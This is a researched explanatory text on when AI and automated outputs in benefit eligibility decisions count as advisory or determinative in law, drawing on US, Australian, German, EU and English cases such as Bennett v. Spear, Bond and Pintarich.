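# Advisory and determinative AI outputs in eligibility decisions: wording, legal effect and fixed rules

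## How an eligibility decision is made and where software enters it

An eligibility decision settles, under a legal power, whether a person qualifies for a benefit, a public job, a licence or a service. Governments make these decisions in very large numbers. In 2020, roughly one American adult in eight received unemployment benefits and nearly 40 million people received food assistance, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). State agencies have run much of this work on computers since the 1970s, and they are now adding artificial intelligence (AI).

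Many agencies set up AI only to advise. Its output is then advisory, which means it informs whoever decides but has no legal effect of its own. The decision rests with an authorised official (a person with the legal power to make it) or a fixed written rule. A determinative output settles the case, either in law or because the people who receive it almost always follow it. An agency can call an output advisory while its staff treat it as final, so this section starts with how each application is handled in practice.

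The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food assistance programme, is a convenient example because its rules are public and very detailed. The federal government sets the main rules, and state agencies take and decide applications.

### An invented household

The example here is an invented benefit, modeled on SNAP but simpler. To qualify, a household of three must have a monthly gross income of at most $2,900 and a monthly net income of at most $2,250. Net income is gross income minus 20% of earnings.

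A household of three with wages of $2,700 a month applies. The pay slip also shows a $300 payment labeled "travel", which may be income or the employer's reimbursement of the worker's travel expenses.

The real programme has the same basic structure. The eCFR's *Income and deductions*, part of the US government's online text of its regulations, requires most households to have a gross income of no more than 130% of the federal poverty level and a net income of no more than 100%. Households can deduct 20% of their earned income and take several other deductions that the invented benefit leaves out.

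### The kinds of software

Four kinds of software turn up in this work, and they differ a good deal in what they can do.

A form-filling bot moves information between screens and files in a set sequence. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP, and its *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) defines bots for state agencies as running on "rule-based, non-discretionary logic". A rules engine applies deterministic rules to the facts of a case. These are written procedures that always give the same result for the same inputs and that a person can trace step by step.

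A statistical risk score estimates how likely a new case is to contain an error or fraud, based on past cases. It measures resemblance to other people's cases and is not a finding about this household's income. A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce likely text in reply. It can read a pay slip or a regulation, but it may answer the same question differently on different runs.

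Federal oversight of SNAP already depends on these differences. A state that wants to use a bot for a purpose USDA has accepted only has to notify the department of a major change, but a state that wants to use AI must get approval first. Its request must explain how it will audit the software's individual actions if somebody appeals.

### From application to decision

The agency first collects facts. A SNAP applicant can file with only a name, an address and a signature, and the agency then has 30 days to deliver benefits to an eligible household. An eligibility worker must interview the household. Under the eCFR rules on applications, the interviewer must do more than read the form back and must "explore and resolve with the household unclear and incomplete information". At this point, the interviewer can ask the invented household what the $300 was for.

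Software already collects some of the information. Arizona uses a voice agent to take households' answers for their periodic reports, and a New Mexico bot registers applications from people already recorded in the eligibility system. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

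Next the agency checks what the applicant reported against documents and government databases. Kentucky scans documents with text recognition software. Georgia has a bot that fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches with existing records for a worker. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026), a survey of state officials, found that five states use AI to extract items such as income figures from uploaded documents for Medicaid, the public health coverage programme for people on low incomes. Risk scores are also used mostly at this step, to pick out files for a second look.

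Extraction is usually clerical. But a tool that reads the household's pay slip and returns a single figure for monthly pay also determines whether the travel payment counts as pay, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

That question belongs to classification, the step where somebody applies legal criteria to the facts. SNAP excludes a travel reimbursement from income if the employer pays it on top of basic wages, it covers an identified expense other than normal living costs, and the worker uses it for that purpose. Any excess over the actual expense counts as income, but the agency may not assume an excess unless the employer or the household indicates one. The word "travel" on a pay slip is little evidence that a payment meets these conditions. Classification is harder in unemployment claims, because an adjudicator must classify the reason a job ended, and the worker and the employer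 sometimes give different accounts.

A rules engine can classify a payment as income or reimbursement only if someone enters the category or the designers set a default in advance, such as counting every payment without a receipt as income. A language model can read the pay slip, the employer's letter and the regulation, then propose a category and give reasons. Seven states in the Medicaid survey use AI for a similar task, helping workers find the policy that applies.

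Once the facts are categorized, applying the criteria is mostly arithmetic and logic, which a rules engine handles well. The number of criteria can still be very large. Ho and colleagues cite a count of 3,600 separate requirements for judging unemployment eligibility in California.

The next step is to approve or refuse the case. Georgia's bot may prepare a renewal but may not certify it, so a worker reviews the file and certifies it. In Illinois, by contrast, a bot processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed, and passes the report to a worker if something has. A Texas bot compares case files with death records and, on a perfect match, updates the case so that a one-person household is sent a notice of adverse action (a refusal, reduction or ending of what a person asked for or already had). In Medicaid, 44 states have systems that automatically close a case when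 no renewal papers arrive. These systems can end coverage for someone whose papers arrived but haven't been processed. To prevent this, 38 states now flag papers received by any route.

The software in those last examples can be simple. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks nine uses of AI in unemployment claims by their probable influence on the outcome. Gathering documents into one file ranks lowest, making a preliminary decision for a human adjudicator ranks near the top, and fully automating the decision ranks highest. Because the ranking depends on the task the software does, a simple script that closes cases would rank above a sophisticated model that translates letters.

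### Power, delegation and discretion

A caseworker's opinion that a household earns too much has no legal effect unless the caseworker has the legal power to act on it. The legislature gives that power to an agency by statute, and the agency or a regulation delegates it to particular office-holders.

SNAP rules are unusually explicit about who may decide eligibility. Under the eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, the people who interview and certify applicants must, with a few exceptions such as disaster relief, be state employees hired under a merit system, which means for ability and not for political loyalty. Volunteers and other outsiders may help people apply, screen them beforehand and gather evidence, but they may not certify anyone. The programme therefore separated helping from deciding long before AI arrived, and it did so by employment status. This may be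 changing. USDA is reviewing the requirement, and its *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which staff from outside the merit system certify applicants.

Discretion is the room the law leaves to weigh circumstances, so that two different outcomes could both be lawful. A SNAP agency has discretion when it decides whether a household's hardship justifies a telephone interview, but it has none over the income limit. Officials also have no discretion in classifying the travel payment, which either meets the terms of the exclusion, in whole or in part, or does not. They still need judgement, because the evidence may be thin and the rule needs interpreting. Officials and software suppliers often treat judgement and discretion as the same thing, and USDA pairs the two words in describing the work that Georgia's virtual agents must leave to merit staff.

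### Notice and hearing

The last steps are notifying the household and giving it a chance to contest the decision. Before an agency cuts or ends a household's SNAP benefits, it must generally send a notice at least 10 days ahead. Under the eCFR rules on adverse action, the notice must explain, in easily understood language, the proposed action, the reason for it and the right to a hearing. A bot can fill in and send this notice. A language model can draft the explanation, but this is riskier because the stated reason must be the actual reason for the action.

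The U.S. Supreme Court established the constitutional right to a hearing before welfare stops in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents had sued over the way officials ended their aid. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified discussed it with them and then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review on paper. If that official also agreed, the aid stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

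The Court held that this was too late. Welfare was a statutory entitlement for those who qualified, so the state could not end it without due process, the fair procedure that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees. Welfare was special because a wrongful termination could deprive the recipient of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The state argued that early hearings would cost money and that it would seldom recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. The Court largely conceded both points but gave them less weight than the recipient's interest. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, thought it absurd to make a government keep paying money it did not owe.

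The hearing can be less formal than a trial, but the recipient must have timely notice of the reasons, a chance to speak in person and question adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. Written statements were not enough because many recipients could not write effectively. Nor was it enough for the caseworker to present the recipient's side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them. The decision maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the determination under review, and must state the reasons and the evidence. An official who relied on a risk score that nobody in the agency could explain would have trouble meeting that last requirement.

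*Goldberg* protects people who already receive aid, so it does not cover the invented household, which is only applying. The household's right to a hearing would come from ordinary regulation. In SNAP, for example, regulations let both applicants and recipients appeal any action affecting their participation, and the State of Oklahoma's *Hearing based on any action relating to a food benefit or case* (2019) repeats this rule for the state's own offices.

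### How far AI had spread by 2026

Agencies have reasons to want help with errors, delays and a growing workload. According to federal figures cited by Ho and colleagues, 45% of SNAP denials in 2023 were improper, because the agency reached the wrong answer or broke procedure. Twenty states met the 30-day limit less than 80% of the time. The workload will grow from January 2027, when most states must check work requirements and renew coverage every six months for many adults on Medicaid.

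Brooks and colleagues counted 22 states using AI in Medicaid as of January 2026, 15 of them in eligibility and enrolment. The most common use was a website chatbot, in 13 states. For SNAP, *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2026), a survey by APHSA (the association of human services agencies) and the Urban Institute, received answers from 39 states. Of these, 32 were using or considering "AI or automation" to reduce payment errors, which could include a simple bot, and 16 already had tools that flag high-risk cases for review. A few states use AI closer to the determination itself, including Michigan, which uses it on food assistance applications (Daily Press, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

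Suppose the invented household applies to an office with all of this equipment. A language model reads the pay slip and classifies the $300 as income or reimbursement. A rules engine tests that entry against the two limits. A caseworker looks at the screen and presses a button, and a bot sends the letter. Only the caseworker holds any legal power, but the rules engine produces the result and the model does the only work that requires judgement. This raises the question of which step is the eligibility decision.

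## When an official statement counts as a decision

Courts had to work out which step in a procedure is the decision long before agencies used AI. Inspectors, medical panels and caseworkers write reports for others to act on, and people harmed by those reports often want to sue before anyone acts on them. The tests that judges developed for these reports now apply to software outputs too, because the tests depend mostly on a statement's legal effect and hardly at all on its author. The Australian case *Pintarich* (2018) is an exception. The court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had actually reached a conclusion.

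### The American test

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how US federal agencies act, usually lets a person challenge an agency's action in court only once it is final. The US Supreme Court set the current test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step does not count. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

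The case concerned the Klamath Project, a system of lakes, dams and canals that the Bureau of Reclamation runs to supply water to farms in Oregon and California. In 1992 the Bureau told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered species of fish. The Service replied with a biological opinion, a written statement of how a project will affect a protected species. It concluded that running the project long term would probably jeopardize both species, and it proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau said it would comply. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches, who expected to get less water, sued the Service but not the Bureau.

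The government argued that the Service had only an "advisory function" and that the Bureau made the decision about the water. The Court unanimously disagreed, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Service was well aware of the "virtually determinative effect" of its opinions. An agency that departs from a biological opinion has to explain why on the record, and the government conceded that agencies very rarely proceed after the Service finds jeopardy. The opinion also set conditions under which the Bureau could lawfully harm some of the fish. If the Bureau ignored those conditions, it and its employees risked fines, and the employees could also face up to a year in prison.

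Scalia used that phrase in deciding whether the farmers could trace their injury to the Service. A plaintiff must show this to have standing, the right to bring a case at all. He treated finality as a separate question and criticized the government for confusing the two. The opinion was final because it changed the Bureau's legal position. The Bureau could lawfully harm the fish only if it met the conditions. The Service's practical influence helped the farmers establish standing, but it would not by itself have made the opinion final.

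Lower courts have since reviewed biological opinions before the receiving agency acted on them. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), a federal appeals court let insecticide manufacturers challenge an opinion that the Environmental Protection Agency had not yet acted on.

Five years before *Bennett*, the Court had reached the opposite result in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). For the 1990 census, the Commerce Department assigned 922,819 military personnel serving overseas to the states in their personnel files, which moved a seat in Congress from Massachusetts to Washington State. Massachusetts challenged the state totals that the Secretary of Commerce had reported to the President. The Court held that the report was not final, because the President sends Congress the statement that entitles each state to its seats, and he could have told the Secretary to revise the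 census even after receiving the report. The Court called the report "more like a tentative recommendation than a final and binding determination". It reached the same conclusion about proposed military base closures in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), because the President was free to reject them.

A president seems no more likely to rewrite the census than the Bureau was to defy the Service. The two cases came out differently because the President could ignore the report without legal consequences, but the Bureau could not do the same with the opinion. Similarly, if a caseworker may lawfully approve a household that the system has marked "not eligible", the mark resembles the census report. If a regulation bars approval until a supervisor clears the mark, it is closer to the biological opinion.

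A statement can also be final without granting or refusing anything. In *U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs v. Hawkes Co.* (2016), the Corps had determined that a property contained federally regulated waters. As The Regulatory Review's *Finality and the Virtues of Jurisdictional Declarations* explains, this confirmed that the companies involved needed a permit, and the Court held that the determination met both parts of the *Bennett* test. By analogy, a binding ruling that a travel payment counts as income could be final before anyone refuses an application because of it.

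The test used to give more weight to practical effects. The Congressional Research Service describes older cases in which an action was final if it was definitive and had an "immediate and practical impact" on the person complaining. *Bennett* effectively replaced that approach, though the Court presented the *Bennett* test as a synthesis of earlier decisions. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, objects that requiring legal consequences effectively keeps an agency's non-binding rules out of court until the agency enforces them. The objection applies well to software, because an output that staff nearly always follow has a large practical impact, but that alone is not a legal consequence under *Bennett*.

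The APA covers only federal agencies, so if a state office denies a household food assistance, the household would instead use its wider right to a SNAP hearing.

### Australia: a decision that a statute provides for

Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 lets people challenge administrative decisions that officials make "under an enactment", but it does not define "decision". The leading interpretation comes from the High Court of Australia in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v. Bond and Others* (1990), a case about eligibility for broadcasting licences.

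Alan Bond was a businessman whose companies held television and radio licences. One of the companies had paid the Premier of Queensland $400,000 to settle a defamation claim, and Bond later implied in a television interview that his business in the state had depended on the payment. After an inquiry, the broadcasting regulator concluded that Bond would fail the "fit and proper person" test for a licence, although he held none himself, and that the companies failed it because he controlled them.

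Chief Justice Anthony Mason wrote that a reviewable decision is one that a statute provides for. It will generally be "final or operative and determinative, at least in a practical sense", and it must settle a matter of substance. A conclusion that an official reaches as a step towards the ultimate decision does not ordinarily qualify.

The finding that the companies were unfit counted as a decision, even though the regulator still had to choose whether to suspend the licences, revoke them or impose conditions. The Broadcasting Act provided for that finding by making a licensee's unfitness a ground for suspension or revocation. The Act did not provide for a finding about Bond personally, so that finding was only a step in the regulator's reasoning, even though the case against the companies rested on it. Bond could contest it, and the facts behind it, only as part of a challenge to the finding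 about the companies.

A step can therefore be indispensable without being a decision. The invented household's eligibility depends entirely on whether its $300 travel payment is classified as income or reimbursement. If it is income, the household's gross monthly income is $3,000, which is above the $2,900 limit. If it is reimbursement, gross income is $2,700 and net income is $2,160, so the household qualifies. Yet unless a statute makes classification a separate determination, *Bond* suggests that the household must wait for the refusal.

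The High Court of Australia narrowed the test further in *Griffith University v Tang* (2005). The university had excluded a doctoral student for misconduct involving fabricated data, and she sued under Queensland's version of the 1977 Act. The majority said an official makes a decision under an enactment only if the enactment requires or authorizes it, expressly or by implication, and the decision itself confers, alters or otherwise affects legal rights or obligations. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the exclusion did not meet the second requirement. The student said it had destroyed her prospects of a career in molecular biology, but the majority held that it changed none of her legal rights.

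*Tang* could matter for public money that a government gives out under a policy with no statute behind it. Queensland's Act separately covers some decisions under publicly funded schemes of this kind, but the federal 1977 Act has no equivalent. A refusal to award a grant under such a federal scheme may therefore not be a decision under that Act, even if it is final.

Under both the federal and the Queensland Acts, making a report or recommendation counts as a decision if an enactment provides for it before a decision is made. The High Court reached a similar position under the general law in *Hot Holdings Pty Ltd v Creasy* (1996). Several applicants wanted an exploration licence over the same land in Western Australia. A mining warden handled the applications and made a recommendation to the minister, who could grant or refuse the licence whatever the warden advised. The Court held that a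 preliminary decision or recommendation has enough legal effect for a court to quash it if the final decision maker must take it into account.

A medical panel's report may be reviewable because a statute provides for it, even if officials often reject the panel's advice. A software tool that the agency bought on its own initiative has no such statutory basis, so its suggestions aren't reviewable on that ground, even if staff accept nearly all of them. A legislature could change that by requiring officials to consider the tool's output.

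### Germany: the administrative act

Germany has a statutory definition. Section 35 of its Administrative Procedure Act defines the administrative act (*Verwaltungsakt*), and the Social Code repeats the definition for welfare benefits. It has several elements:

- **An authority takes the measure.** A software supplier is not an authority, so a result on its server has no official status until the agency adopts it.
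- **The authority uses public power under public law.** An agency that buys computers is an ordinary customer under private law.
- **The measure regulates something.** It grants, refuses or orders something, or it establishes a person's legal status with binding force. Information, advice and preparation do none of this.
- **It concerns an individual case.** A new income limit for every household is a general rule.
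- **It aims at a direct legal effect outside the administration.** A caseworker's memo to a supervisor has no such effect, even if the supervisor always agrees.

A letter refusing the invented household meets every element of a decision. The language model's note that the $300 is income is not a decision, because it regulates nothing and stays inside the office.

Much of German procedure depends on whether a statement meets this definition. Before an authority issues an act that interferes with someone's rights, it must normally give that person a chance to comment. It must also normally give reasons for a written act. The act takes effect when the authority notifies the person, who usually has one month to object. If the person doesn't object in that time, the act generally becomes binding, even if it was wrong. German lawyers then call it final, which can confuse anyone used to American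 law, where people can start to sue once a decision is final.

### Preparatory acts in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union has a similar rule for the EU's own institutions. In the leading case, *IBM v Commission* (1981), IBM asked the Court to annul a letter in which the European Commission had opened a competition case against the company and set out its objections.

The Court said that people can challenge a measure, whatever its form, if its binding legal effects bring about a distinct change in their legal position. Where a procedure has several stages, they can normally challenge only the final measure that definitively sets out the institution's position, not the preparatory acts that lead up to it. The Court dismissed IBM's case because the letter set out what IBM had to answer but did not require it to change how it did business.

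IBM could still raise any legal defect in the letter if it later challenged the Commission's final decision. The Court also accepted that people can immediately challenge a step that ends a special procedure separate from the main one.

### Finality, legal effect and reviewability

People often confuse three properties in these cases. Finality, in the ordinary sense, means that the body has finished deciding the matter. Legal effect means that somebody's rights, duties or powers have changed. Reviewability means that a court or tribunal will hear a challenge. The three are especially hard to separate in American law, because a court will call an action "final" only if it has legal effect.

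Another Australian case, *Ainsworth v Criminal Justice Commission* (1992), shows that an official report can harm people without having legal effect. A Queensland commission published a damaging report about suppliers of gaming machines without first hearing from them. The High Court would not quash the report, because it had no legal effect, but it did declare that the commission had treated the suppliers unfairly.

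| Statement | Had the body finished? | Legal effect? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klamath biological opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| President's statement to Congress in *Franklin* | Yes | Yes | Not under the APA |
| Finding that Bond's companies were unfit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finding that Bond himself was unfit | No | No | Only through the finding on his companies |
| Exclusion of the doctoral student in *Tang* | Yes | No | Not under the Queensland Act |
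| Commission's report in *Ainsworth* | Yes | No | Yes, for a declaration |

The Court did not review the President's statement under the APA because it would not treat the President as subject to that Act unless Congress had expressly said so. That reason was unrelated to the statement's effect. The Court did consider whether the census method was constitutional, and upheld it.

### Four outputs

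Suppose the software gives the invented household a **risk score** of 82 out of 100, and the office sets the file aside for a second look. The score is advice under all four systems, because the household's application is still open and its rights haven't changed. That could change if a regulation required an in-person interview for every score above 80, because the score would then affect what the household had to do. European data protection law has its own test. The Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a score can itself be a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

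A "not eligible" recommendation on a caseworker's screen is not legally a decision if the caseworker is free to approve the household anyway, even though it sounds like one. In Australia, that status would change if a statute provided for the recommendation. In Germany, the recommendation would remain an internal step until the office notified the household of the refusal.

A **failed data match** means only that two records disagree. Say a household reports wages of $2,700 and a state database shows $3,050. If a caseworker then asks for another pay slip, the request is procedural. An Australian court would treat it as "conduct", which people can usually challenge only on the ground that the procedure was unfair. A German court would normally hear the complaint only together with a challenge to the final decision. If the system instead closes the case and sends a notice, the closure is the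 decision and the mismatch is its reason. The household should then appeal the closure and argue that the database is wrong.

The **refusal to process an incomplete form** may have the most serious legal effect of the four, although it looks the most clerical. A name, an address and a signature are enough to file for SNAP, so an online form that won't submit without an income figure stops applicants from filing when they are already entitled to. SNAP also calculates the first month's benefit from the day of filing, so a household that is blocked on the 1st and can't file until the 16th loses about half of that month's benefit.

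If the household gives up, no later decision will correct the refusal, which then ends the matter whatever the agency calls it. People can sometimes challenge the refusal as a failure to act. The APA allows courts to compel action an agency unlawfully withholds, and the Australian Act covers a failure to make a decision. German authorities may not turn away an application within their remit just because they think it inadmissible or unfounded. An applicant may still have trouble proving what happened, since a form that failed to submit may leave no record at the agency.

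### What a person loses, and why courts accept it

When an output counts as advice, the agency usually does not have to tell the person about it, explain it or offer an appeal against it. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the right to a hearing before welfare stops arises only when the agency proposes to stop it. A high risk score gives no such right, even if it leads to document requests that delay a family's food assistance by three months. If the agency then approves the family, there may be no adverse decision to appeal.

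If the agency refuses, the household can challenge the refusal and the steps behind it. Mason stressed in *Bond* that review of the ultimate decision exposes the reasons for it and the process that led to it. But this works only if the household can see the steps. If the language model classifies the $300 as income and the refusal letter says "income exceeds the limit", the household may never learn that the classification depended on an interpretation of the word "travel".

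The main argument for treating such outputs as advice concerns the effects of letting courts review them as decisions. Bond and his companies sought review of eleven decisions, findings and rulings from one inquiry, and challenged essentially the same matters again as "conduct". Mason feared that a broad definition of "decision" would fragment the administrative process and make it less efficient. He also thought that general review of findings of fact would radically change the courts' relationship with the executive. In *IBM*, the Court of Justice said that early review would make it rule on questions before the Commission had settled its own position.

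Applicants also have reasons not to want every output treated as a decision. Many wrong outputs do no harm because a worker corrects them, and a lawsuit over each one would slow down everybody's application. A decision can also start a deadline for objecting. If every score and data match were an administrative act, a German household might have a month to object to each or lose the chance.

These are good reasons to make people wait when an official will look at the case afresh and the file will show what the software produced. They are much weaker when the output disappears from the file or no later decision comes. As the High Court noted in *Tang*, people can also seek review of federal action under the Australian Constitution and the Judiciary Act, where the limits from *Bond* do not apply. For most benefit claimants, though, a constitutional suit is a poor substitute for a refusal letter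 that explains how the agency classified the $300.

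## How the wording of a letter, result or online answer changes its legal effect

Agencies tell people where they stand through letters, screen messages and chatbot answers. The wording sometimes goes further than anything an official has decided, and legal systems differ on how much legal effect it then has. In the Australian tax case *Pintarich*, the court gave the wording less weight than the thoughts of an officer who had not read it.

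### The letter that nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) told him he owed $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. The tax commissioner may remit (cancel) interest on several grounds, including special circumstances that make it fair to do so. Pintarich's accountant asked for full remission.

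The request went to Ian Celantano, an ATO officer in Hobart, who telephoned Pintarich in early December. The two men remembered the call differently, according to the trial judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2017). Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could show his bank. Celantano wrote in his own note that Pintarich must pay the tax while the ATO considered the interest.

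Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. In it, the ATO agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it described as a "payout figure" that included an estimated interest charge. The sum was only $17,352.68 more than the tax debt Celantano had in mind. He did not read the letter before it went out, and the ATO, quoted by Accountants Daily, later explained that the system did not let him view or change it.

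Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO kept sending him statements that showed a growing balance. In May 2015 it refused most of the remission and demanded another $344,604.90. It later told him that the letter was an error, and in May 2016 it remitted part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to take out the loan. Pintarich sued, arguing that the ATO had already used its power to remit in December 2014 and could not use it again to give him less.

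### Why the majority found no decision

The trial judge thought the letter most naturally covered the tax debt and the interest that would build up until payment. Pintarich lost his appeal to the Federal Court of Australia by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), even though all three judges read the letter to mean that the ATO had agreed to accept the sum in full discharge of both the tax and the interest on his account.

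Justices Mark Moshinsky and Roger Derrington held that a decision to remit interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but nobody at the ATO had gone through the mental process. Celantano wrongly believed that he could not remit more than $75,000, so he never decided whether Pintarich deserved remission. He had decided to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay, but the majority treated that as a separate matter.

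The majority accepted that the result might look unfair and make official letters less reliable, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. They added that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter communicating a decision did not reflect a conclusion somebody had reached.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Duncan Kerr agreed with the majority about what the letter meant. His argument for holding the ATO to it had five steps.

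1. The two elements describe what a decision usually involves. They come from *Semunigus*, a refugee case in which everyone agreed that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion. The dispute there was about when he could no longer change it.
2. People can make decisions without thinking about them, and can make decisions they did not intend. When a council in Western Australia let one of two rival organisers hold a polo tournament on a beach, it also refused the other, even if it gave that application no separate thought. A court order that contains a slip is still an order.
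3. Agencies already use software to decide cases without any human reasoning, so the law's idea of a decision has to change with practice.
4. A court should therefore ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision.
5. Celantano had the power to remit the interest, was handling this request, and meant to send Pintarich a letter. Nothing warned Pintarich of a mistake. Celantano was in the same position as an official who dictates a letter and signs the typist's faulty version without checking it.

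Kerr concluded that the ATO could not disown the letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He also found it artificial for the ATO to treat one part of the letter as its decision on the payment date and another part as no decision at all.

The third step has little to do with the facts, since a person chose the template and the computer only filled in a letter. The rest of the argument holds without it. Kerr's main worry was that an agency could avoid being bound by its own letters. The majority's reply about evidence only partly answers this, because the evidence in this case came from the ATO's officer and his notes, which a taxpayer cannot see when the letter arrives.

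Kerr's approach also has a drawback. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* quotes the ATO's figure that it used the same template 82,217 times in a year. If the wording alone settled the matter, one badly drafted sentence could cancel interest in many cases that nobody had considered. But under Kerr's reasoning, an agency can sometimes treat a mistaken decision as legally invalid and make it again. The ATO chose not to argue this.

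### How the ruling has fared

The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in *Pintarich* in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and doubted that such cases would stay rare. She cited a count of 29 provisions in Australian federal law that avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by letting computers make decisions on an official's behalf. OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, now treats express legislative authority as required whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation (*Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026).

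The ATO replaced the unclear wording in the template and accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them. But it maintained that nobody can tell from a document alone whether it records a decision. Sladen Legal objected that this leaves taxpayers to work out what the ATO has decided. A later review by Australia's Tax Ombudsman still found inconsistent decisions, vague guidance and poor communication in the ATO's handling of interest remission.

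The Federal Court of Australia returned to the subject in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026). The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can order a platform to remove abuse aimed at an adult. Celine Baumgarten had posted on X about a primary school teacher who ran a "Queer Club". An officer at the regulator concluded that the post did not meet the legal test for removal, and she had no authority to order removal herself. But she sent X a "complaint alert" through its portal for legal requests, citing a section of the Online Safety Act as the legal basis. X blocked the post in Australia.

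The Commissioner argued that because the alert was informal, there was no decision for a tribunal to review. All three judges disagreed. The tribunal could consider what the alert conveyed and how X understood it, and the officer's belief that she was only making a request was not decisive. Justice Christopher Horan added that the result might differ if an agency made clear that its message was not a removal notice and imposed no legal duty.

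The judges did not overrule *Pintarich*. Horan pointed out that Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, whereas the officer in *Baumgarten* had deliberately chosen to send the alert. The cases also differed because Pintarich needed an effective decision that would block a later one, while Baumgarten needed only a decision that a tribunal could review, even if it was invalid.

Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, suggests that agencies may no longer be able to avoid review by arguing that no human mind produced an automated output. The law firm Moray & Agnew thinks officials should now treat *Pintarich* with caution, but it also sees a danger in giving informal messages legal effect too readily. If an informal message can turn out to be a removal notice, a platform that ignores one might later face a penalty, and Instagram left the same post up after a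 complaint about it. The judges answered that a notice can be open to review and still be too defective to enforce.

Together, the two cases may put Australian claimants in an odd position. They have a fair chance of getting a tribunal to review a computer-generated refusal that no official has read, but an approval produced the same way may have no legal effect.

### Germany: what the recipient could understand

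German courts interpret an authority's letter by asking how a reasonable person in the recipient's position, knowing what the recipient knew, could understand it. They borrow this test from the Civil Code's rules for interpreting declarations. They disregard the official's private intention and interpret unclear wording against the authority. Courts use the test to decide both whether a letter is an administrative act and what it grants.

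A German court that read Pintarich's letter as the three Australian judges did would probably have treated it as a remission. The authority could still correct an obvious slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, at any time. To undo a less obvious mistake, it would have to withdraw the remission, and German statutes restrict withdrawal when someone has relied on a favourable administrative act in good faith.

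A letter can also promise a decision without making it. Section 38 of the Administrative Procedure Act defines an assurance (*Zusicherung*) as an authority's promise to issue, or not to issue, a particular administrative act later. The promise binds only if the competent authority gives it in writing. If the law requires the authority to hear other people or involve another authority before issuing the act, it must do so before giving the assurance. The authority is no longer bound if the facts or the law change so much that it would not, or lawfully could not, have given the assurance had it known of the change. The Social Code has a matching rule for welfare benefits.

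Suppose a German office wrote to the invented household, "We will approve your application once your employer confirms that the $300 is a travel reimbursement." If the competent office signed that letter, the household could insist on the approval when the confirmation arrived. The same sentence on the telephone would not bind the office, because the promise must be in writing. A chatbot's answer would normally not bind the office either, since written form usually requires a signature or one of the secure electronic substitutes that the law allows.

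### England: a clear promise without qualifications

Under the English doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court may stop a public body from unfairly going back on what it led people to expect. A claimant's first obstacle is usually the wording of the promise.

The leading statement comes from a tax case, *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990). Investors in the Lloyd's insurance market had bought bonds whose repayment value rose with an index. They and their advisers had asked tax officials whether the increase would count as capital or income. They understood the replies to mean capital, but the Inland Revenue later taxed the increase as income.

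Lord Justice Thomas Bingham held that the Revenue could be bound by what its officials had told a taxpayer, but only if the taxpayer had disclosed all the relevant facts, made plain that they wanted a considered ruling, and explained how they meant to use it. The ruling also had to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The investors in the case lost because their approaches and the replies did not meet these conditions.

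In one eligibility dispute, much depended on the word "British". In 2000 the British government announced payments of £10,000 to surviving prisoners of the Japanese in the Second World War, including "British" civilians. It later limited the civilian payments to people born in the United Kingdom or with a parent or grandparent born there. Former internees who had been British subjects but lacked that link challenged the limit. In *Association of British Civilian Internees: Far East Region* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that the announcement was not a clear promise to pay everyone who had been a British subject. A later challenge, *Elias* (2006), succeeded on a ground unrelated to the wording, when the same court held that the birth requirement was unlawful race discrimination.

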